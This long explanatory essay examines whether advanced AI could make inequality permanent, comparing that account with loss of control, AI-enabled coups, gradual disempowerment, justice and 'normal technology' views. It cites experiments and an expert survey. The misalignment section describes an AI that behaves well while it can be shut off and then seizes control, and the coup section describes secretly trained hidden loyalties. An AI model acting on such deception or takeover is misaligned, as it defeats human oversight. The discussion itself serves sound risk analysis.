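Today, some newcomers also overtake old fortunes by starting companies, and young people save from their wages. Neither would remain possible if AI systems became the entrepreneurs and wages became trivial compared with income from capital. A family that spent its capital could then never earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a progressive global tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the most patient of those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

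Inequality could become permanent without growing, though. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument in which equally good AI advisers give everyone the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and each family keeps its place for ever. Giving small savers better access to investments would prevent the spiral Trammell and Patel fear, but people without savings would stay at the bottom.

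### Objections about returns and human work

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. For that to happen, capital would have to keep growing without limit relative to labour, unless machines could replace people perfectly in every task. New machines would then have to earn more than they cost to own, however many already existed. Albrecht thinks fast progress raises the cost of ownership, because next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine must earn at least 33% a year. If returns fall below that, capital stops accumulating, and its share of income might level off at 70% or 80%.

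In the imaginary country described earlier, where the richest tenth own 70% of the capital and earn 30% of the wages, a capital share of 70% would give them 58% of all income. That is very unequal, but workers would still receive 30% of national income and could still strike. Albrecht's argument gives more reason to doubt total dependence on capital than to doubt a long period of extreme inequality.

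A household's advantage in returns also tends to fade. In Wossnig's simulation, based partly on studies of actual household wealth, about 92% of that advantage persists from one year to the next, so half of it disappears in about eight years. If the three-point advantage in the table faded at that rate, the faster-growing fortune would end up only about 1.4 times as large as the other, however long both lasted. Death and the arrival of poorer newcomers also help keep the simulated distribution stable, with a wealth Gini of about 0.63. A rich family keeps pulling ahead only if its advantage persists, which might happen if investors above a certain size always had access to better deals.

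Another objection is that people may keep paying for work done by humans. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects workers to move into a "relational sector" of services that customers value partly because a human provides them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for such services could keep labour's share high. Once people have plenty of everything machines can make, they may prefer a concert ticket to more goods. The population limits the supply of workers, so the price of human work could rise as machine-made goods became almost worthless.

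Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Other things, such as land and natural beaches, will also remain scarce, and rich people may never tire of buying military strength, longer lives or influence through philanthropy. Human services also take up customers' time, and a person may not want to spend an evening at a concert if machines offer something far more enjoyable. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation currently total less than 0.6% of national output. Even if that share grew enormously, most of it could go to a few stars.

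Competition between AI companies may not prevent permanent inequality, because it would give a person with no job and no capital nothing except lower prices. *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, rejects the idea that a few AI companies will control the technology and collect massive profits. Past technologies partly support this view. Railways, for example, created more wealth for their users than for their builders.

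### Heirs, trusts and taxes

Large fortunes have usually shrunk over time. Arnott and Bernstein (2015) disagreed with Piketty, arguing that rich families lose their wealth through spending, charity, taxes, bad investments and division among heirs. The World Economic Forum's *Why Piketty is wrong about inheritance* (2014) gives the Rockefellers as an example. It adds that inheritance can reduce relative inequality, because a small bequest may double a poor household's wealth while a much larger one adds only a small percentage to a rich household's.

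How much dividing a fortune among heirs reduces each household's wealth depends on family size and marriage. Over a 30-year generation, a fortune growing at 6% a year becomes 5.7 times as large, while average incomes growing at 3% become 2.4 times as large. If two children inherit equal halves and marry people without wealth, each new household is about 18% richer relative to average incomes than the parents were. With three children, each household is about 21% poorer by the same measure. If two heirs each marry someone with an equally large inheritance, each new household has as much wealth as the undivided fortune.

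AI could weaken several of the forces that Arnott and Bernstein list as eroding fortunes. Good AI advisers would prevent many bad investments, and longer lives would postpone division among heirs. Trusts can stop heirs from spending the capital. *Of Piketty and Perpetuities* (Kades, 2019) warns that American states that now allow perpetual trusts could create a hereditary nobility of families with ever-growing wealth. Taxes and charity would remain, but the owners decide how much to give, and whoever controls the government sets the taxes.

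Trammell and Patel think redistribution would in some ways become easier. A government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters may have fewer moral qualms about taxing inherited wealth than earnings. The obstacle is that capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. With a 5% return, the low-tax country takes around a decade to reach twice the capital of the high-tax one. With a 100% return, this happens within a year.

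Albrecht objects that a capital tax could hurt workers even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and governments take half of all capital income, investments must earn 8% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. He points out that Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality depends on capital being highly responsive, but their tax works only if capital is unresponsive.

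This objection is serious for the decades when most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages become a small part of income, because people then have little pay to lose and could gain more from the payments that the tax finances. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that in a world as rich as the one Trammell and Patel describe, a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort, if the government could still collect it.

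A small tax would not stop ownership from concentrating, though. The economist Tom Holden, whom Mowshowitz discusses, thinks governments should tax consumption, because consumption is what makes people better off and taxing capital slows growth. Trammell and Patel reply that only spreading capital itself keeps power widely shared. In Wossnig's simulation, which is not a forecast, a wealth tax lowers the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a universal payment hardly changes it. But a wealth tax on residents does not reach foreign owners, so a country that imports its AI could support its citizens and still lose ownership of most of its economy.

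### What has reduced inequality before

No unequal order has yet proved permanent, but in Scheidel's account only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, the richest 1% received 19.9% of income in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing had destroyed much of the value of their property. Scheidel finds that democracy, education and economic crises have rarely reduced inequality on that scale by themselves, and that inequality has usually returned after the violent shocks passed.

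Critics point to large reductions in inequality without such violence. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet the richest 1%'s share of income fell from more than a fifth in 1903 to about a twentieth by 1980, as unions, schooling and the welfare state expanded. Inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s. The economist Branko Milanovic, in *Global Inequality* (2016), distinguishes "malign" forces such as war and epidemics from "benign" ones such as education and social spending. Scheidel answers that the threat of war helped raise taxes even in neutral Sweden, and that the Latin American decline was modest. Both sides could be partly right, since voters can choose to keep a wartime tax for decades.

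Piketty has also become more hopeful. Chicago Booth Review's *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society* (2022) introduces his later book, *A Brief History of Equality*, which documents a long movement towards equality since the end of the eighteenth century.

Advanced AI could make both violent shocks and peaceful reform less effective at reducing inequality. The Black Death raised wages by making workers scarce, but a similar plague would not raise the wages of survivors whose work machines could do. Governments that fought mass wars needed the cooperation of millions of soldiers and factory workers, and could justify heavy taxes on the rich by pointing to everyone else's sacrifice. A government with a robot army would need much less cooperation and could suppress a revolution more easily. Peaceful reform in Sweden relied on unions whose members employers could not replace, and AI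 could make those workers replaceable.

Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary people would lose all their leverage. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy, for example with biological weapons, as well as from the ability to produce. They also suggest that a society could deliberately preserve some of this power, much as people go to the gym after giving up physical work. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who thinks such threats would not work because people's share of useful military power would also fall to zero. Rulers would also have a strong reason to closely watch a population that could kill millions. Elections, courts and constitutional limits on the use of force are more promising, provided a society secures them while its rulers still depend on its people.

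### A lasting division without extinction

Someone could accept that inequality might last for ever and still think it matters little compared with extinction. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting futures this way.

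The essay divides the expected benefit of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the futures in which people avoid one. If the action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, its benefit is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term comes from making survival more likely, and the second from making the surviving world better. In the essay's example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. With *K*₀ set at 1, the calculation is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government, although it lowers the expected value of the future.

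The same formula applies to inequality. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and a fairer initial division of resources would make the future 2% better for as long as it lasts. The benefit is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, as much as reducing existential risk by 1.8 percentage points. The 2% figure is invented. A loss of that size would be far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

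Forethought considers three reasons why futures might fall into two groups. First, good societies might all converge on the best one, while a permanent dictator could learn what is right and not care. Second, there might be a limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations would come close to, but there is no similar limit to how bad one can be. Third, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, so a future not devoted to it would have little value by comparison. Even then, different groups could control different parts of space, and the total value would depend on how much the best group controlled.

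Because of that last possibility, a lasting division of resources would matter even if nobody died. Star systems are so far apart that a defender might hold one against a much stronger attacker, in which case the first allocation could last indefinitely. According to the essay, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

The argument is mainly about whose values guide the use of resources, which is a different question from how equal people are. A few generous owners might use a galaxy's resources better than a billion shareholders who disagree with each other. The argument supports concern about permanent inequality if concentrated ownership leads to worse decisions or if the gap is bad for the people at the bottom, but it does not establish either.

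### Doubts about predicting lock-in

Outsiders have often ended social orders that rulers tried to make permanent. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of Tokugawa Japan, which largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated order for more than 200 years. In 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up guns again and adopt Western institutions. A government that ruled the whole world would have no such competitors, but none has ever existed, so there is no historical record from which to estimate how long one would last.

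AI might also remove some internal causes of change. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human supporters can lose faith in a regime, while AI supporters could stay loyal permanently. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that an AI enforcing a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals had not changed. These advantages depend on people first learning to give an AI the goals they intend, because otherwise the system could preserve a goal that nobody chose.

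Property may be less durable than Trammell and Patel assume. Mowshowitz notes that their scenario needs people to keep control of AI, AIs not to accumulate most of the capital themselves, and courts to protect claims of unlimited size. Property rights have often failed to survive much smaller upheavals. If they failed again, today's shareholders would not become tomorrow's permanent aristocracy, though whoever replaced them might be no better. (Control by a small group or by the AIs themselves is a separate danger from unequal wealth.)

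Forecasts this long also need several assumptions to all hold. Seb Krier, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that each part can be plausible while the whole forecast is fragile. Suppose permanent inequality requires that automation becomes nearly complete, property rights survive it, owners defeat every attempt at redistribution, and no later shock upsets the result. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, permanent inequality would have about a 6% chance. The figure is only an illustration, and there may be other routes to the same outcome, but a 6% chance of something irreversible would still be alarming.

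Another critic, Andrew Cote, compares such forecasts to someone in 1850 predicting that countries without coal would be desperately poor two centuries later. The economist Robin Hanson replies that physics is much better understood now. Even if we can use physics to calculate how much energy a star can supply, that does little to help us predict whether people will agree to tax its owner.

Nobody can observe that inequality will last forever, so researchers would have to look for signs that it was becoming harder to escape or reverse. They could measure whether children of poor families still overtake children of rich ones, how long families keep an advantage in investment returns, and whether governments elected on a promise to tax large fortunes still collect the money.

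## How this view differs from other accounts of large-scale AI harm

A permanent division between the owners of AI and everyone else would resemble several other disasters that researchers fear, most of which leave ordinary people with little power. Researchers disagree about who takes that power, whether any human keeps it, and how much people's incomes matter. The table gives typical versions of six accounts, beginning with inequality.

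| Account | What people lose | Who or what causes it | How fast | Can people reverse it? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Income, opportunity and equal standing | Owners, employers and governments, often without intending it | Years to generations | Yes, while voters can still change taxes and laws | Redistribution, wider ownership, fairer decision systems |
| Loss of control to misaligned AI | Control of the future, and possibly their lives | AI systems with goals that nobody intended | Often suddenly | Probably not | Safer training and testing, limits on who can build powerful AI |
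| AI-enabled seizure of power | Checks on their rulers | A leader or small group | Days to a few years | With great difficulty | Audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Competition, with no single culprit | Years to decades | Less and less as it goes on | Limits on AI's authority, stronger democratic institutions |
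| Justice and human rights | Rights, fair treatment and a say in decisions | Companies, governments and global economic rules | Already under way | Often for institutions, too late for many victims | Enforceable rights, organised workers, fairer global rules |
| AI as normal technology | Jobs, trust, equality and democratic quality | People and organisations pursuing their own interests | Decades | Usually, if institutions adapt | Resilience, regulation of particular uses, competition |

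### Loss of control to misaligned AI

An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against the intentions of the people who develop or use it. In the version that worries researchers most, developers train a very capable system without noticing that its goals differ from theirs. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any goal. It therefore behaves well while people can still switch it off, and takes control once they can't. The standard illustration is an AI that takes over the world's resources to make more paperclips, because making paperclips is its goal.

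People could lose control of an AI system even in a society with no inequality. Wealth would offer no protection, because the shareholders of the company that built the system would lose control along with everyone else. Taxes and wider ownership would therefore do little to prevent this outcome. Researchers who fear it mostly work on giving AI the intended goals, detecting deception and keeping systems contained.

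### AI-enabled seizure of power

An AI that always obeyed its user would still be dangerous if the user wanted to overthrow a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup plotters today need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, the plotters would need far less cooperation.

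"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several routes to seizing power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person, and the loyalty might go unnoticed when the army adopted them. A small group could also have sole use of the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

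Davidson and colleagues want companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest capabilities among several independent groups. Governments could buy AI from more than one supplier and require military systems to obey the law instead of a single commander.

A general with modest savings could carry out a coup of this kind in a country where incomes are fairly equal. Concentrated ownership would make a coup easier because fewer people would control the necessary systems, but taxing the owners' profits would still leave them in control.

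A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a human coup could give misaligned AI an easy opportunity to take over. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could hardly use people to supervise it at the same time.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if nobody set out to take it. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests. One is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which the paper presents as more important, is that these systems cannot run without people. An employer has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and an army has to feed its soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

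The argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of American output. Companies therefore earn most of their revenue by making things that people want. Most consumers get their money by working, so if AI did the work, less money would reach households unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to serve those households. AI systems might also make more of the decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring.

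Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of education. Labour laws also make people more expensive to employ, and few such rules apply to AI. Expecting automation can speed it up. If students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, which leaves fewer capable people to compete with the AI.

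Companies run by people would not have to fail for this to happen. Suppose they grow by 5% a year while companies run by AI grow by 15%. If the AI-run companies start with 1% of the economy, they will have about half of it after 50 years. The human-run companies will by then be more than 11 times their original size, so their managers may think nothing is wrong. After a century, the human-run companies will have about 1% of the economy.

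This would be an example of *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain comfortable, or even become richer, while the share of economic decisions they make shrinks towards zero. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop producing necessities because other customers pay more. Entertainment could still be almost free, since producing it would take little more than cheap AI.

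### Culture and government without people

In the cultural part of the argument, beliefs, stories and customs spread from person to person. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit could weaken if AI systems produced most stories and news and learned from each other's work. An idea could then survive because machines reproduced it easily, even if it did people no good.

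Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and people kept control over whether the character persisted, because companies now usually adjust their models to prevent the behaviour.

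In the milder version, human culture does not have to decline. The paper compares this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. The cultural argument is the hardest of the three to test, partly because culture also shapes what people want. If people came to prefer AI companions and AI-written stories, researchers would disagree about whether those people had lost anything.

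The political part of the argument has more historical evidence to support it. People have some power over a government that needs their work, taxes and military service. *Rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position.

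A government with AI soldiers and police would have little to fear from protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI what laws to pass and what existing laws meant, and citizens might need AI to understand any of them.

Oil income does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

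Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can influence the governments that might restrain them, and governments can influence the voters who might restrain them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

Redistribution could solve an economic problem but make citizens more dependent on politics at a time when their political influence is also weakening. A government that taxes its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it taxes AI instead and citizens live on the payments this funds, they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

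Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the problem first, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much of national income goes to AI rather than to labour or ordinary capital. They also suggest limits on AI's right to own property, progressive taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. A country that limited its use of AI could fall behind those that didn't, so the most powerful economies might be the ones whose citizens had the least influence.

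They describe mechanisms and do not estimate how likely the outcome is. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, gives a 50% chance that people gradually hand control to advanced AI and die out as a result, but this is a personal judgement. *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the example of the two kinds of company, if the AI-run businesses lost their growth advantage after 20 years, their share of the economy would stop growing at only about 6%.

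### Whether anyone remains in charge

However unfair an unequal society is, some people are still in charge of it. Its owners make decisions and can choose to share, and other people can try to persuade, tax or overthrow them. Gradual disempowerment may leave nobody in charge. In a fully disempowered society, even a billionaire who wanted to help might be unable to change where it is heading.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents' actions. Harm that arises this way is harder to prevent by finding and stopping a culprit.

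Kulveit's team cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were rich and powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution, yet they lost power to entrepreneurs. The owners of AI companies could similarly lose power to their own systems if anyone who insisted on understanding every decision earned less than rivals who let AI decide.

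An owner whose AI does what she wants has not obviously lost control, any more than a shareholder loses control by hiring a good manager. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if each system follows its instructions, competition between the systems could produce a world that none of the owners wanted. The strength of this reply depends partly on the number of owners. A few thousand people could agree to limit AI's authority more easily than a billion could, so concentrated ownership might make complete disempowerment less likely while increasing inequality. Rivalry between countries would make any such agreement harder to keep.

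Disempowerment can also occur without inequality. Suppose that everyone in the world owned an equal share of all AI capital and let AI managers run it because those managers earned the highest returns. Everyone would have the same income. If the owners later became unable to understand or overrule the managers, they would all have lost control equally.

### Justice and human rights

Writers on justice look at the rules and institutions behind a disaster, and at who suffers from it. In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones (2023) argues that research on global catastrophic risk has concentrated too much on individuals and small groups. "Error" means accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, and "terror" means deliberate attacks. She wants researchers to study the economic, legal and political systems that shape what such people can do, and to ask who benefits from a risk, who is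 exposed to it and who bears the burden of reducing it.

Her main example is climate change. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52% of carbon emissions and the poorest half for 7%. The average person in the richest tenth therefore caused about 37 times the emissions of the average person in the poorest half. The countries most vulnerable to climate change are mostly poor ones that contributed little to it. Warming has probably also increased global economic inequality by about 25% over 50 years, because it helped growth in cool countries and harmed it in warm ones.

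Attempts to reduce a risk can worsen injustice. Hydroelectric dams have forced poor communities from their homes, and policies that encouraged fuel made from crops pushed up food prices. Jones thinks governments can reduce risk and injustice together, for instance by closing coal mines and retraining the workers.

In this account, inequality helps cause the climate catastrophe and determines who suffers most from it. Both points can hold even if inequality is not a catastrophe in itself. AI may fit this pattern less well than climate change does, since a misaligned system could come from a fairly equal society and harm rich and poor alike. Jones's questions about who is exposed and who pays would still help in designing a response.

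Other writers in this tradition focus on the companies. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* repeats the group's earlier argument that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. Its *A Roadmap for Action* proposes building political power by focusing on working people's material conditions. These remedies look much like those for inequality, but the reason for them is the harm people already suffer, such as being wrongly denied a benefit by software, whether or not that harm is part of a larger disaster.

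### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inequality deserves more attention than AI takeover but is probably not an existential risk. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. It lists increasing inequality and concentration of power among AI's likely harms, along with job losses, weaker democracy and entrenched discrimination. These harms would come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, such harms are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones.

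They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning one that further research might show to be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They also expect companies to test AI in minor roles before giving it important ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early.

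They write that their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They distinguish it from Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms weaken society before a final shock, because her hypothesis still relies heavily on attackers. They think the harms they describe are "unlikely to be existential" but extremely serious.

This judgement follows from their wider view that organisations adopt AI slowly and that people will keep control of important decisions. Slow change gives a government more time to respond, but a change that takes 40 years can be as hard to undo as one that takes four. The essay also excludes military AI, so it offers little evidence that a government could not use AI to take power.

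Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. Their proposals include support for a free press and fair labour markets, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and competition between AI suppliers. They oppose *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open models.

Policies meant to prevent loss of control to AI can conflict with those meant to reduce inequality. People who fear losing control may want only a few closely watched companies to build AI, but this would reduce competition and concentrate wealth. Open models that anyone can use may appeal to people concerned about inequality, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

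Critics dispute the assumption that change will be slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will spread quickly and that researchers should not give a risk low priority just because it is speculative. The journalist Derek Thompson takes a middle position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that AI has been slow to affect the labour market so far, noting ordinary economic growth and low unemployment, but he thinks its dangers could justify extraordinary government action.

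Kapoor and Narayanan reply to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions would delay access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They say governments should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. Their reply is about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defenders can patch software and suppliers can screen orders, but families that have lost their income to automation need a different kind of protection.

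Narayanan and Kapoor have since said, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for slow, diffuse harms. Paul Ohm notes in the legal review Jotwell that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as job losses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative", but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

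### A comfortable country without power

In one hypothetical country, a few thousand people own nearly all AI capital. Everyone else receives a secure income twice today's median but has no influence over the government.

People who worry about inequality would disagree about this country. If the owners receive 90% of all income and everyone else shares the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is about 0.90, far higher than in any country today. The Atkinson index with logarithmic utility would also show a loss of about 90%. Yet nobody is poor, so Frankfurt, who cared about whether people have enough, might find nothing wrong with the incomes. Anderson, who wanted people to live as equals, would object strongly. Both indices would be the same if everyone could vote, so they don't measure the worst thing about the country, which is that not everyone can.

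Someone concerned only with misaligned AI would see no disaster yet, because the AI obeys its owners. They would want to know whether it will keep obeying them.

For Davidson and colleagues, it would matter how the owners gained power. If they used AI to overthrow an elected government, the catastrophe has already happened, even if everyone else receives a generous income. Most people would be just as powerless if the owners had gained power over 40 years through lobbying and legal changes, but there would have been no coup for an audit to prevent.

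Kulveit and colleagues discuss a very similar case. They write that people could live well on a basic income and still suffer an enormous loss of potential, because they could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. They would also question the word "secure". The owners don't need anyone's work, taxes or votes, so the payments continue only as long as the owners want them to.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example in which job losses leave people unable to afford basic needs. A secure income would prevent that outcome. A government guided only by this example could therefore conclude that it had solved the problem, even if its citizens had no power.

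The case is simpler to assess in terms of human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to an adequate standard of living, which the country fulfils, and a right to take part in government, which it violates from the first day. That violation would be wrong even if elections returned a year later. Jones's approach would also involve asking about people abroad, who might supply the country's minerals or suffer its pollution without receiving any of the income.

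Narayanan and Kapoor would probably regard the country as a very serious failure but doubt that it would get this far before institutions responded. The case is difficult for them because their remedies depend on courts, regulators and legislatures that answer to the public. Resilience would have to prevent this outcome, because ordinary policymaking could not repair it afterwards.

A guaranteed income solves the problem only for people whose main concern is poverty. The arrangement would be an existential catastrophe only if it spread to most of humanity and never ended.

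### The dispute over attention

Supporters of these accounts also compete for public attention and research funding. In a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford complained that warnings about superintelligent machines had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called these warnings "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI, which might already be increasing inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

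The argument intensified after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded with an editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Some critics added that talk of all-powerful future machines suited the companies selling AI.

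*Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between extinction and harms that are certainly happening.

Inequality is hard to classify as either a present harm or a future risk. Crawford treated it as a present harm that warnings about the future obscured, while accounts of gradual disempowerment connect job losses directly with the possible end of human control. That connection has begun to reach a general audience. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment as perhaps the hardest disaster to stop.

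### Experiments on the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

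The researchers randomly assigned one group of participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

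The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column is adjusted because testing many hypotheses produces some striking results by chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
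|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The only result that suggests distraction came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. The larger third study did not reproduce this. Based on its figures, the true change was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect on this rating is unlikely. Participants in all groups of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

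The result is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or job losses. But participants gave their ratings soon after reading a handful of headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. They also came from an online survey panel, so the study did not test effects on editors, donors or legislators. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it uses the study to declare the distraction claim simply untrue.

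People who campaign on AI may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate the threat to their own lives. Their tests of campaign messages suggest that people are more concerned about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems, but the tests do not show that this concern will lead people to vote or protest.

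Crawford's original complaint about money remains untested. Survey participants can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings. To find out whether the 2023 statement diverted resources, researchers would have to compare grants, hiring and legislation before and after it, and estimate what would have happened without it. They might find that the statement took money from work on inequality, or that alarm about extinction attracted new money and led to laws that dealt with both.

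## How experts, the public and the law classify it

Experts on AI risk tend to rate concentrated power and inequality as potentially catastrophic, but the American state laws that define "catastrophic risk" leave both out. Much of the difference comes from how the experts and the laws define a catastrophe.

### A survey of 272 experts

The most detailed expert ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

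The study covered 24 risks over five years. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who saw a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would give that level 20 points. Each expert did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. The researchers then averaged the answers.

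| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

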